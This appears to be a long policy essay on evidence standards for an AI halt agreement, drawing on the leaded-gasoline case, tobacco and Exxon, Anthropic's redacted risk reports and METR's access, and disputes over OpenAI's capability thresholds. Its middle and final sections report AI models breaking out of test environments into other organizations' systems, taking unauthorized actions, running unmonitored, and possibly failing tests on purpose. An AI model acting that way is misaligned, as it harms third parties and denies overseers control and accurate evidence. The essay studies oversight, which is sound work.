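The additive makers and refiners sued. They won before a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, then lost five to four when the full court reheard the case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that to endanger is to threaten, and that a hurricane endangers a town even if the town comes through untouched. Elsewhere in the same law, Congress had let the agency list pollutants that have "an adverse effect" on health, which did require actual harm. Wright reasoned that Congress must have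 meant something different by "endanger".

Ethyl argued, as a fallback, that the threatened harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected that too, because danger depends on severity as well as likelihood. On this view, a 1% chance of killing a thousand people is roughly comparable to a 10% chance of killing a hundred, though the court did not adopt a formula.

The companies also argued that the agency had to rely on facts alone. Wright pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a version of the law requiring "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence, but Congress had dropped this wording from the final text. Certainty was also unavailable for practical reasons. Lead emissions had been at their current level for at most twenty years, less than a lifetime. Everyone breathed polluted air, so there was no unexposed group to study, and nobody could ethically poison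 volunteers to speed up the research. The agency could therefore draw conclusions from trends, theory and preliminary data.

Ethyl's last main argument was that lead from gasoline must be dangerous "in and of itself" before it could be regulated. The court replied with an example in which lead from the air gives a person 30 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, which is safe, and lead from food gives another 30. The total of 60 is dangerous, but under Ethyl's argument neither source could be regulated.

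The ruling has limits. Wright said the agency could not act on "hunches or wild guesses" and had to give rational grounds for its conclusions. He also noted that the agency had found the risk of harm to be "significant" and had ordered a gradual reduction rather than an immediate ban. The decision rested partly on deference to the agency's reading of the law, which American courts have not owed since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024. But Congress adopted the court's approach in 1977, when it amended the section to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

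In *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, three of the four dissenting judges joined an opinion by Judge Wilkey. He agreed that the agency could consider other sources of lead, but said it had to show that gasoline added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant hazard. Wilkey thought the majority's distinction between actual and potential harm made no sense for leaded gasoline, which people had used for fifty years. If it was going to hurt people, he argued, the best evidence would be that it had already done so. He wrote that professional gamblers calculate risks from facts and would smile at any other method.

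Wilkey could cite strong evidence from the record. Every federal department that commented on the EPA's first two scientific reports had rejected their conclusions. A senior health official complained that the agency had made its decision on other grounds and was now looking for a health reason to speed it up. Wilkey also objected that the agency had issued its third report on the same day as the final regulation, and that the report relied on new studies its critics had no real chance to answer. Only one company had managed to submit a substantive critique of the draft.

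Later research supported the EPA. Bridbord and Hanson say that rivalry explained some of the opposition within the government, since the health department had just lost staff and powers to the new agency. They wrote the regulation, so they are not neutral, but the government later changed its view, and a committee that the health department set up in 1975 recommended phasing out leaded gasoline. The industry had paid for most of the research done during the fifty years of use that Wilkey cites, which weakens his point. His complaint about procedure is stronger, since a party can deserve a hearing and still be wrong about the science. The thirty-day deadline ended the agency's delay, but it also left the critics less time to reply.

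The main lesson for an agreement to halt AI is that its choice of verb can settle who bears the burden of proof. If the halt applies when a system "has caused" serious harm, the burden falls on the people who want to stop, but if it applies when a system "will endanger" the public, they can act on a forecast they can defend. Even Wilkey's stricter approach would not rule out a halt before anyone was hurt, because a test in which an AI system completes a dangerous task is an observed fact that could support a forecast in the way he wanted.

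### The same argument over AI

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had written to Newsom against the bill. They said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, objected to a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks," and worried about American competitiveness. They accepted that the risks might justify precautions eventually, but thought current evidence suggested otherwise. Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation must be "based on empirical evidence and science." Casper and colleagues,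 who quote these passages, selected them as critics. Newsom also objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size rather than by use, and he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made the case more carefully in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard." They also called for a registry, testing, incident reports and monitoring, so they weren't against all regulation, though they didn't say what part regulators should play in these.

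There are good reasons for such a standard. People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any powerful technology, and if a frightening forecast were enough to justify restrictions, governments would have no clear place to stop. Restrictions also do harm, even if the feared catastrophe never comes. A halt would postpone whatever medicines and discoveries the halted system would have produced. It might also stop a careful developer while a careless one carries on, and a false alarm would make the next warning harder to believe. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, added that governments should first understand the marginal risk of AI, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. A law can take some of these concerns into account. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could ban an additive only after finding that the likely replacement would not be equally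 dangerous. An AI agreement could similarly require the decision body to consider who would continue the work if one developer stopped.

But cost estimates can be speculative too. Opponents of the lead regulation warned that it would endanger as many as 50 refineries. According to Bridbord and Hanson, one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the lead rules. Requiring firm evidence of harm while accepting forecasts of economic damage favors inaction.

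Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof can keep people from getting the evidence it requires, because developers choose much of what they disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate dangers too closely, since lawyers commonly warn them that written records of a danger can be used against them in court. And a good safety record may be weak evidence of safety if the possible harm is rare and severe. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

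Casper and colleagues' solution depends on the kind of rule. They call a rule substantive if it limits what developers may do with their systems, and procedural if it governs how developers go about it. Duties to register large models, assess their risks, admit outside evaluators or report serious incidents are procedural. These duties cost little and produce information, so ignorance about AI is a reason to adopt them now. For substantive rules, Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone, though not necessarily a decisive one.

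Their argument shows that governments should require testing and disclosure long before anyone proposes a halt, so that better evidence exists when the dispute comes. It doesn't show that governments should stop AI development on thin evidence, because a halt is about as substantive as a rule can be.

The two camps are closer on this than their titles suggest. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They count predictions, simulations and attempts to make a system misbehave as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, including outside evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. If officials accept that definition of evidence, a developer answering a warning has to explain what is wrong with the prediction,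 rather than simply point out that nobody has been hurt.

People still dispute how much evidence a halt would need. Casper and colleagues fairly complain that the 2024 article proposed four milestones, such as a classification of AI risks and research on marginal risk, without saying what would count as reaching them, and that existing work had arguably reached some already. They end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who said, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." "Always" goes too far, because a demand for proof can be honest and useful if the person making it says beforehand what result would be enough, which Kehoe never did.

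### Rules that move the burden

Drug regulation comes close to the rule that Kehoe's opponent wanted in 1925. An American company may not sell a new drug until it has shown through controlled trials that the drug is safe and effective. The company has a strong reason to run those trials and finish them quickly, because it earns nothing from the drug until the regulator approves it. But the wait harms patients who would have benefited from a good drug. Officials may also become too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug are easier to see than people who died waiting for a good one.

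Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under such a rule, a developer could not gain sales by prolonging an argument about its tests.

However, requiring approval before release would not halt development. While the regulator considers an application, the developer could keep using the model internally. Unlike a drug awaiting approval, the model could do research, including work on building the next one. A law could require approval before training instead, but then the developer would have no finished system to test. The regulator would have to rely on earlier models, the size of the planned training run and forecasts of what it would produce, which is the sort of evidence that Lofgren and her colleagues called hypothetical.

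A "cannot rule out" standard applies to existing systems. A developer must treat a system as having a dangerous ability unless tests exclude it. OpenAI used the phrase in 2026, and a halt agreement could use this standard to trigger a halt.

The standard of proof changes the incentive to test. Suppose an agreement requires testers to exclude, with 95% confidence, a success rate of 1% or more on a dangerous task. If a system's true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a rate of 1%, this chance drops below 5% at 299 attempts, so a system that fails 299 times in a row meets the requirement. Ten failures in a row exclude only rates above about 26%.

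Suppose a developer's system has failed all ten attempts so far. If the testers must prove danger, the developer can continue, and more testing can only hurt it. If the developer must rule danger out, it needs another 289 failures, so it has good reason to run the attempts promptly.

The member states would have to choose the figures of 1% and 95%, because no experiment can determine them. A system that fails a test might also succeed with better software, or might have failed on purpose, and no developer could comply with a rule that required tests to exclude every such possibility. Defenders of leaded gasoline used this argument against reversing the burden of proof. Nriagu quotes one of them, J. F. Cole, who wrote in 1975 that nobody can be absolutely certain that a substance is safe. Cole was right about that, and an impossible standard would also discourage testing, since a developer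 that cannot pass has no reason to pay for tests. The agreement would have to list in advance the tests, tools and number of attempts that count as enough, and update the list as methods improve.

A developer may readily say that it can't rule out a dangerous ability if this only obliges it to tighten security, since it would lose little by being wrong and would look responsible. If the same statement obliged it to stop training, it would have reason to contest every test. Voluntary statements of this kind are therefore poor evidence of how developers would behave under a halt agreement.

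Moving the burden of proof also gives a developer more reason to hide unfavorable results, because they do more damage to its case. If the system in the example succeeded once, the testers would need 473 attempts instead of 299 to reach the same conclusion. A developer that left out the one success could report 299 failures and pass.

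## Keeping the decisive evidence inside the company

A developer that tests its own system learns the result before anyone else. If the result is unwelcome, the developer can publish only the reassuring part, or hold everything back until the decision body has met. It can also choose not to run the test. None of this requires a false statement, and outsiders can't easily challenge it because they have to suspect that a result exists before they can ask for it. These tactics are also cheaper than the tobacco companies' method, since the developer doesn't have to pay for research.

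The best-known precedent comes from the fossil fuel industry. Scientists at Exxon projected global warming accurately while the company and its trade association told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on.

### Exxon's projections and its public statements

Exxon began studying carbon dioxide seriously in the late 1970s, and journalists uncovered many of its internal documents in 2015. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how good the research had been. They gathered the temperature projections that the company's scientists had reported in internal documents and published papers between 1977 and 2003. The scientists had modeled some of the projections themselves and taken others from outside researchers.

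Supran and colleagues used two methods to compare each projection with the warming that followed. The first compared projected and observed temperature trends. But a forecaster who understands the climate perfectly can still get the trend wrong by misjudging how much fuel people will burn, so the second compared how much warming each projection implied for a given increase in the heating effect of greenhouse gases. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent with what happened. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in academic and government projections of the period.

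In the report that Governor Newsom requested, Bommasani and colleagues write that Exxon's researchers modeled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". This misreads the range, which is the share of projections that proved accurate, not how close each one came.

In public, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed projections of future climate in 1999 as resting on "completely unproven climate models" or speculation. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had taken a similar position for years. In 1980 it published a booklet that promoted more use of fossil fuels and played down the climate risk. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford engineer had told the institute's task force six months earlier that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

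In April 1998, a few months after governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a group that included an Exxon representative drafted a communications plan at the institute. The group wrote that it would achieve victory when average citizens recognized uncertainties in climate science, and it proposed to recruit and train scientists who were new to the public debate. *The New York Times* reported on the plan the same month. Because the plan was a draft, it is better evidence of what the group wanted than of what the companies later did.

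ExxonMobil replied to the 2023 study that people who say "Exxon knew" draw the wrong conclusions. It has long argued that its critics mistake internal debate for a disinformation campaign, and it cites a New York judge who praised its staff in 2019. The reply has some merit. Exxon's scientists published many of their findings in journals, where any official could read them. The size of future warming was also uncertain in the 1990s, and a chief executive may honestly doubt his own staff's models. The 2019 ruling helps the company less, because it concerned whether Exxon had misled investors about how it accounted for future climate costs, and the judge said it was not a climate change case. The reply also does not explain why Raymond called the models unproven without mentioning that his own scientists' results agreed with them.

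Exxon mostly hid its agreement with the evidence, since others already had the evidence itself. The US National Academy of Sciences had published an estimate of warming comparable to Exxon's in 1979, and governments did little with it. Some later contested the findings of their own climate panel. This weakens the conclusion of Bommasani and colleagues, in the California report, that independent assessment of the energy companies' research could have given officials what they needed to act. An admission from the companies would have deprived opponents of an argument, but nobody can say how much sooner governments would have acted.

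Bommasani and colleagues' conclusion from tobacco is better supported. They call transparency necessary but insufficient, because companies can distort public understanding of available evidence, and they want outsiders to verify what companies disclose. They also argue that secrecy was a bad deal for the tobacco companies, which had to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion in the first 25 years of a 1998 settlement with the states. The prospect of a similar settlement may not deter an AI developer that cares more about a few months than about a lawsuit decades later. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

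The case for outside assessment is stronger for AI than it was for climate, because a university could build its own climate model but cannot test an AI system the developer has not released.

### How AI developers manage information about risk

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies to sort these practices into four kinds. A company can influence what research takes place, control who sees it, shape how far people trust it, and avoid recognizing a risk. Recent events at Anthropic illustrate all four, partly because Anthropic has let outsiders see more than most developers do. None of these events shows an attempt to delay a decision.

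The first kind includes the choice of where to look. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet by mistake, and found three break-ins to other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some records. The company noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and then found a fourth break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic appears to have missed the fourth case because it was hurrying to disclose the others. But a developer that wanted to know less could search narrowly on purpose, and its report would look much the same.

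A few words can shape how people read the evidence. In a report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which the company's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording matched the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close the figure was to two or how unsure the company was.

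Anthropic also wrote to Congress about the break-ins, calling them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the models to the internet. This is limiting acknowledgment, because the letter treated the models' behavior as a fault in the test setup. The company later walked the letter back, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. In its own assessment, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions, because the models discounted signs that they were attacking real systems.

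### What METR saw and what the public saw

Control over who sees the evidence is the best documented of the four, because METR has read both the redacted version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that the company published and the internal version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public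 evidence suggested.

The withheld examples altered the reasons for the verdict but not the verdict itself. If a system is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, the next system may be unsafe. A decision body told only that the risk was low would not know that it could soon rise.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review, but did neither. It did redact a deeper investigation that METR published sixteen days later. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people had worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted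 most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a legitimate commercial reason, and under an agreement to restrain AI it would also be a safety reason, because publishing one developer's best methods would speed up all the others. But the same evidence helps establish whether AI research has accelerated enough to trigger a halt. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted, and list much of what it could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check METR's judgment where it mattered most.

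Before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because nobody can tell whether an evaluator that publishes only a verdict has been careless or too friendly to the company. Other developers could also learn from the published details, and scientists with no stake in going faster could join the argument. She accepts that evaluators will never be completely transparent. METR's own report on an incident at another developer described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

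A halt agreement would not have to meet Cotra's standard in full. The assessment panel could see everything and publish only part of it, as long as the developer could not choose what the panel saw. Four rules might achieve this.

### A duty to report incidents and test results

Developers have promised some reporting. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second-lowest security standard. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims to share information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. In both cases the developer decides whether its model meets the condition, and if it concludes that the model does not, the government may never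 learn that there was anything to dispute.

Exceptions for commercial secrets raise the same difficulty. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes the commitments that leading developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which let a company withhold information from the public if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company should still give more detail to trusted bodies such as its home government. But it decides for itself whether the exception applies, and it faces no penalty for deciding in its own favor.

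California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. But most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model that broke into a stranger's computers and hurt nobody might not count, and neither would a test result that showed a dangerous new ability. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but they write the summaries themselves.

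The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, wants such duties "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes." This makes some sense, because officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important one. But a rule that depends on impact would apply too late for a halt. An agreement could instead require developers to report every run of listed tests within a few days, so they wouldn't have to decide whether a result was serious.

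As with registered tests, a developer could still experiment privately first. It could also delay a listed test until the system was in use, though fixed testing dates would prevent this. Competitors can learn from detailed results which training methods work, so only the panel should receive the results in full.

### Protecting employees who speak out

An employee may know about a test that the company never reported. In 1995 Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, testified about what the company knew, and it sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. AI companies have used such agreements too. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after Vox reported on them.

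Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear whistleblower protections. SB 53 now forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found an alarming result would have to rely on more general laws, as would many contractors.

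Even with broader protection, a developer could limit what any one employee knows by dividing the work among small teams. It is also becoming easier to have AI agents run the tests and write up the results, in which case very few people may see an alarming one. An employee who does see it has to judge alone whether it matters, while risking a career in a small industry. Such protection therefore works better for flagrant concealment than for an ambiguous score that the company has decided to interpret generously.

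Protection also needs limits, because an employee who can copy test results may be able to copy training methods or customers' conversations, and a disgruntled one could damage the company by releasing them. An agreement could protect disclosures to the assessment panel, including good-faith disclosures that turn out to be mistaken, but not disclosures to the public. The panel would then need staff who could request the records within a day of receiving a complaint, before anyone deleted them.

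### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that they would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished systems. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese report headed *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Like Access*, wrote that by mid-October six METR staff had company equipment, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company had no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic therefore could not stop METR from announcing a conclusion, but as the November assessment showed, it kept the right to redact and could remove much of the supporting evidence.

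Such access addresses the main weakness of a reporting duty, since evaluators can look for results that nobody has reported. It can also help indirectly, as when Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was preparing records for METR. When outsiders run a test themselves, the developer no longer learns the result first. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an account of its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed eleven weeks later, when the company could still interpret the findings but could no longer withhold them.

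Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has too few people, its only authority is what Anthropic grants and can take back, and it is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an auditor with comparable personal ties would probably have to withdraw. METR's lack of independent authority is the most serious problem for a halt agreement. METR has published unwelcome findings despite its ties, but those findings have not yet forced Anthropic to give up a training run. A company facing a halt would have far more reason to end the arrangement.

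Companies would find it harder to send away government evaluators. The draft SAFE AI Act, which a few members of Congress are circulating, would place them inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, during which developers could train several generations of models. Amodei also supports requiring embedded evaluators by law and includes them among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), although he considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

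Bank supervision can fail even when supervisors see the problem. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators can likewise see the evidence and still lose months if nobody has to act on their reports. They also cannot find what was never recorded, such as a spoken decision to postpone a test, and a team of six would have to rely on the company's own tools to search 481 million records.

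This rule puts more legitimate secrets at risk than any other, because evaluators with an employee's access can see unreleased models, training methods, security weaknesses and perhaps customers' data. One might later work for a competitor. If the evaluators come from a government, the company may fear that they will pass its methods to the military, and other member states may fear that they will protect a company from their own country. An international team would make favoritism less likely but would show each country's most valuable technology to citizens of its rivals. The agreement could restrict evaluators to the company's premises and bar them from working for competitors for some years, but it would probably then have trouble recruiting capable people.

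### Holding silence against the developer

Adverse inference is the presumption that withheld evidence is unfavorable. To apply it, the panel has to know that a result should exist, but no one has to find the result.

How much the panel can reasonably infer depends on what other reasons developers have for silence. Suppose that the panel sees a 20% chance that a system is above its capability threshold. Suppose also that a developer in this position would withhold 90% of alarming results, but would withhold 45% of reassuring ones too, because they contain trade secrets. By Bayes' rule, its silence raises the chance that the system is above the threshold to

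(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.45) = 33%

That would hardly justify a halt. Suppose instead that the panel can receive results in confidence, so developers withhold only 9% of the reassuring ones. The same silence then raises the chance to 71%. A secure channel for trade secrets therefore protects honest developers and makes a refusal to share results more incriminating.

The rule gives developers a reason to avoid tests that might go badly, because a developer that never runs a test has nothing to withhold. An agreement could close this gap by applying the same presumption to any required test that the developer has not run by the deadline. The presumption would also have to cover destroyed records, or a company could delete a bad result and truthfully say that it had nothing to hand over. But American federal courts may presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only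 if they find that the party meant to deprive the other side of them, which brings back the problem of proving motive.

Judges can also be reluctant to use the power. In a World Trade Organization dispute over aircraft subsidies, Canada refused to give a panel details of the financing for a sale of jets, and the panel declined to hold this against Canada. On appeal in 1999, the organization's Appellate Body confirmed that panels may draw adverse inferences from such a refusal and said it might well have done so itself, but it let the panel's decision stand.

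An agreement could require the panel to treat a missing result as evidence that the system has crossed the threshold, unless the developer produces the result within, say, ten days. This would be harsh on a developer that had lost its records by accident, or whose own government had forbidden it to release them. A developer that had lost its records could repeat the test. One forbidden to release them would face a halt because of its government's secrecy, but that government, as a member state, would have agreed to the rule.

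## Disputing what the threshold means

A developer that has handed over every test result can still argue that the results do not meet the written definition. It accepts that its system did what the testers saw, but contends that the definition describes something different or worse. This is cheaper than funding research and does not require hiding anything. It requires only a sentence that two people can read differently, and capability thresholds contain many of these because the people who write them usually have not seen the systems they are describing. A developer that controls the text can also rewrite it, or propose a measure that gives another answer.

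In 2026 OpenAI argued over the meaning of its own safety rules, announced that it would rewrite them and proposed a new measure of progress. It did this in public and gave reasons for most of it, so the record is unusually full, but it does not show that the company was trying to gain time.

### OpenAI's thresholds and who interprets them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical need them during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

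People inside OpenAI fill nearly every role. The company's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework follow the same process. This is fast, but the people who judge whether a system has crossed a threshold also interpret the threshold and can amend it, and outsiders who disagree cannot appeal.

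### February: which safeguards a High model needed

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, which OpenAI published on February 5, 2026, reports that the model passed the company's cutoffs on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI did not regard these results as proof that the model was High, but said it could not rule that out.

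For a model at that level, the framework lists safeguards against misuse by customers and, if the company uses the model widely internally, safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the misalignment safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

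The text gives some support to both readings. In the table of thresholds, one column describes the risk and the next lists the safeguards the company must have. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the risk column, in a sentence about how a model might escape the company's controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy. Calvin's reading follows the safeguards column. OpenAI's reading treats each safeguard as a response to the risk beside it, so the safeguard would be pointless where that risk cannot arise.

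An appendix partly supports OpenAI, because it lets the company satisfy the requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. But that evidence is supposed to come from tests of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests and was relying on substitutes.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI noted signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Yet the model solved none of the challenges in an outside laboratory's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In the laboratory's other tests, it sometimes gave up or, against instructions, asked for hints.

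Because the evidence was unsettled, the outcome depended on the burden of proof, which OpenAI placed differently for the two abilities. It treated the model as having High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If the company had also asked whether it could rule out autonomy, it might have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the threshold. A threshold that combines two conditions should state who must prove each one.

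The complaint could have become the first test of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling had followed by early December.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices match Californian and European law. It leaves OpenAI's older framework in force and notes that the older one "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". There are good reasons to keep legal duties separate from a company's own, more ambitious aims. But a critic who thinks OpenAI has broken a promise may now have to establish which document contains it and whether the law covers that document.

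### July: whether the models that broke out were Critical

In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level.

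A model can meet the Critical definition for cybersecurity in two ways. One is to develop, without human help, working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. But he noted that nobody could say whether the flaws they had used covered "all severity levels", and that OpenAI might argue a model had to exploit a more serious class of flaw to cross it. The definition also leaves open how many systems count as "many" and whether a site that hosts AI models is "critical". A model could instead meet the threshold through a novel attack, which avoids the question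 of severity but depends on how new the attack was and how general the goal was.

A developer that loses the argument over one adjective can dispute the next. These objections aren't silly, because a threshold for the most serious danger should be hard to reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already described this threshold as "extremely high".

OpenAI did not raise any of these objections with Nolan. When she asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, it did not answer, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On September 1 it described Astra, a different model, as "the first model we are designating at this level", which implies that it had never classed the unreleased July model as Critical. The announcement did not specify which part of the definition the July model had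 failed to meet. Silence can also prolong a dispute, because critics cannot rebut an interpretation that nobody has stated. But OpenAI had just lost control of its own models and had good reason to find out what they had done before classifying them.

The break-in also affected the February dispute, because OpenAI could hardly say that its newer models lacked long-range autonomy when the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

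The stricter reading of the February clause might not have prevented it. The clause covers "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have disputed whether that described the models, which were taking a test at the time.

### August to November: the Astra pause and the new rules

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on August 18 and in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1.

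| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided or announced | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls | Testing, and work that met the controls |
| August 18 | Astra "may" be Critical; the company would revise its framework | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks that had already ended; its largest planned run, still on hold | Smaller training runs, other research and products |
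| August 28 | New safety requirements were in place | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which restarted |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were good enough for release | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident rather than to the threshold, although the pause also covered some of Astra's training. The company later released Astra. It had planned to limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

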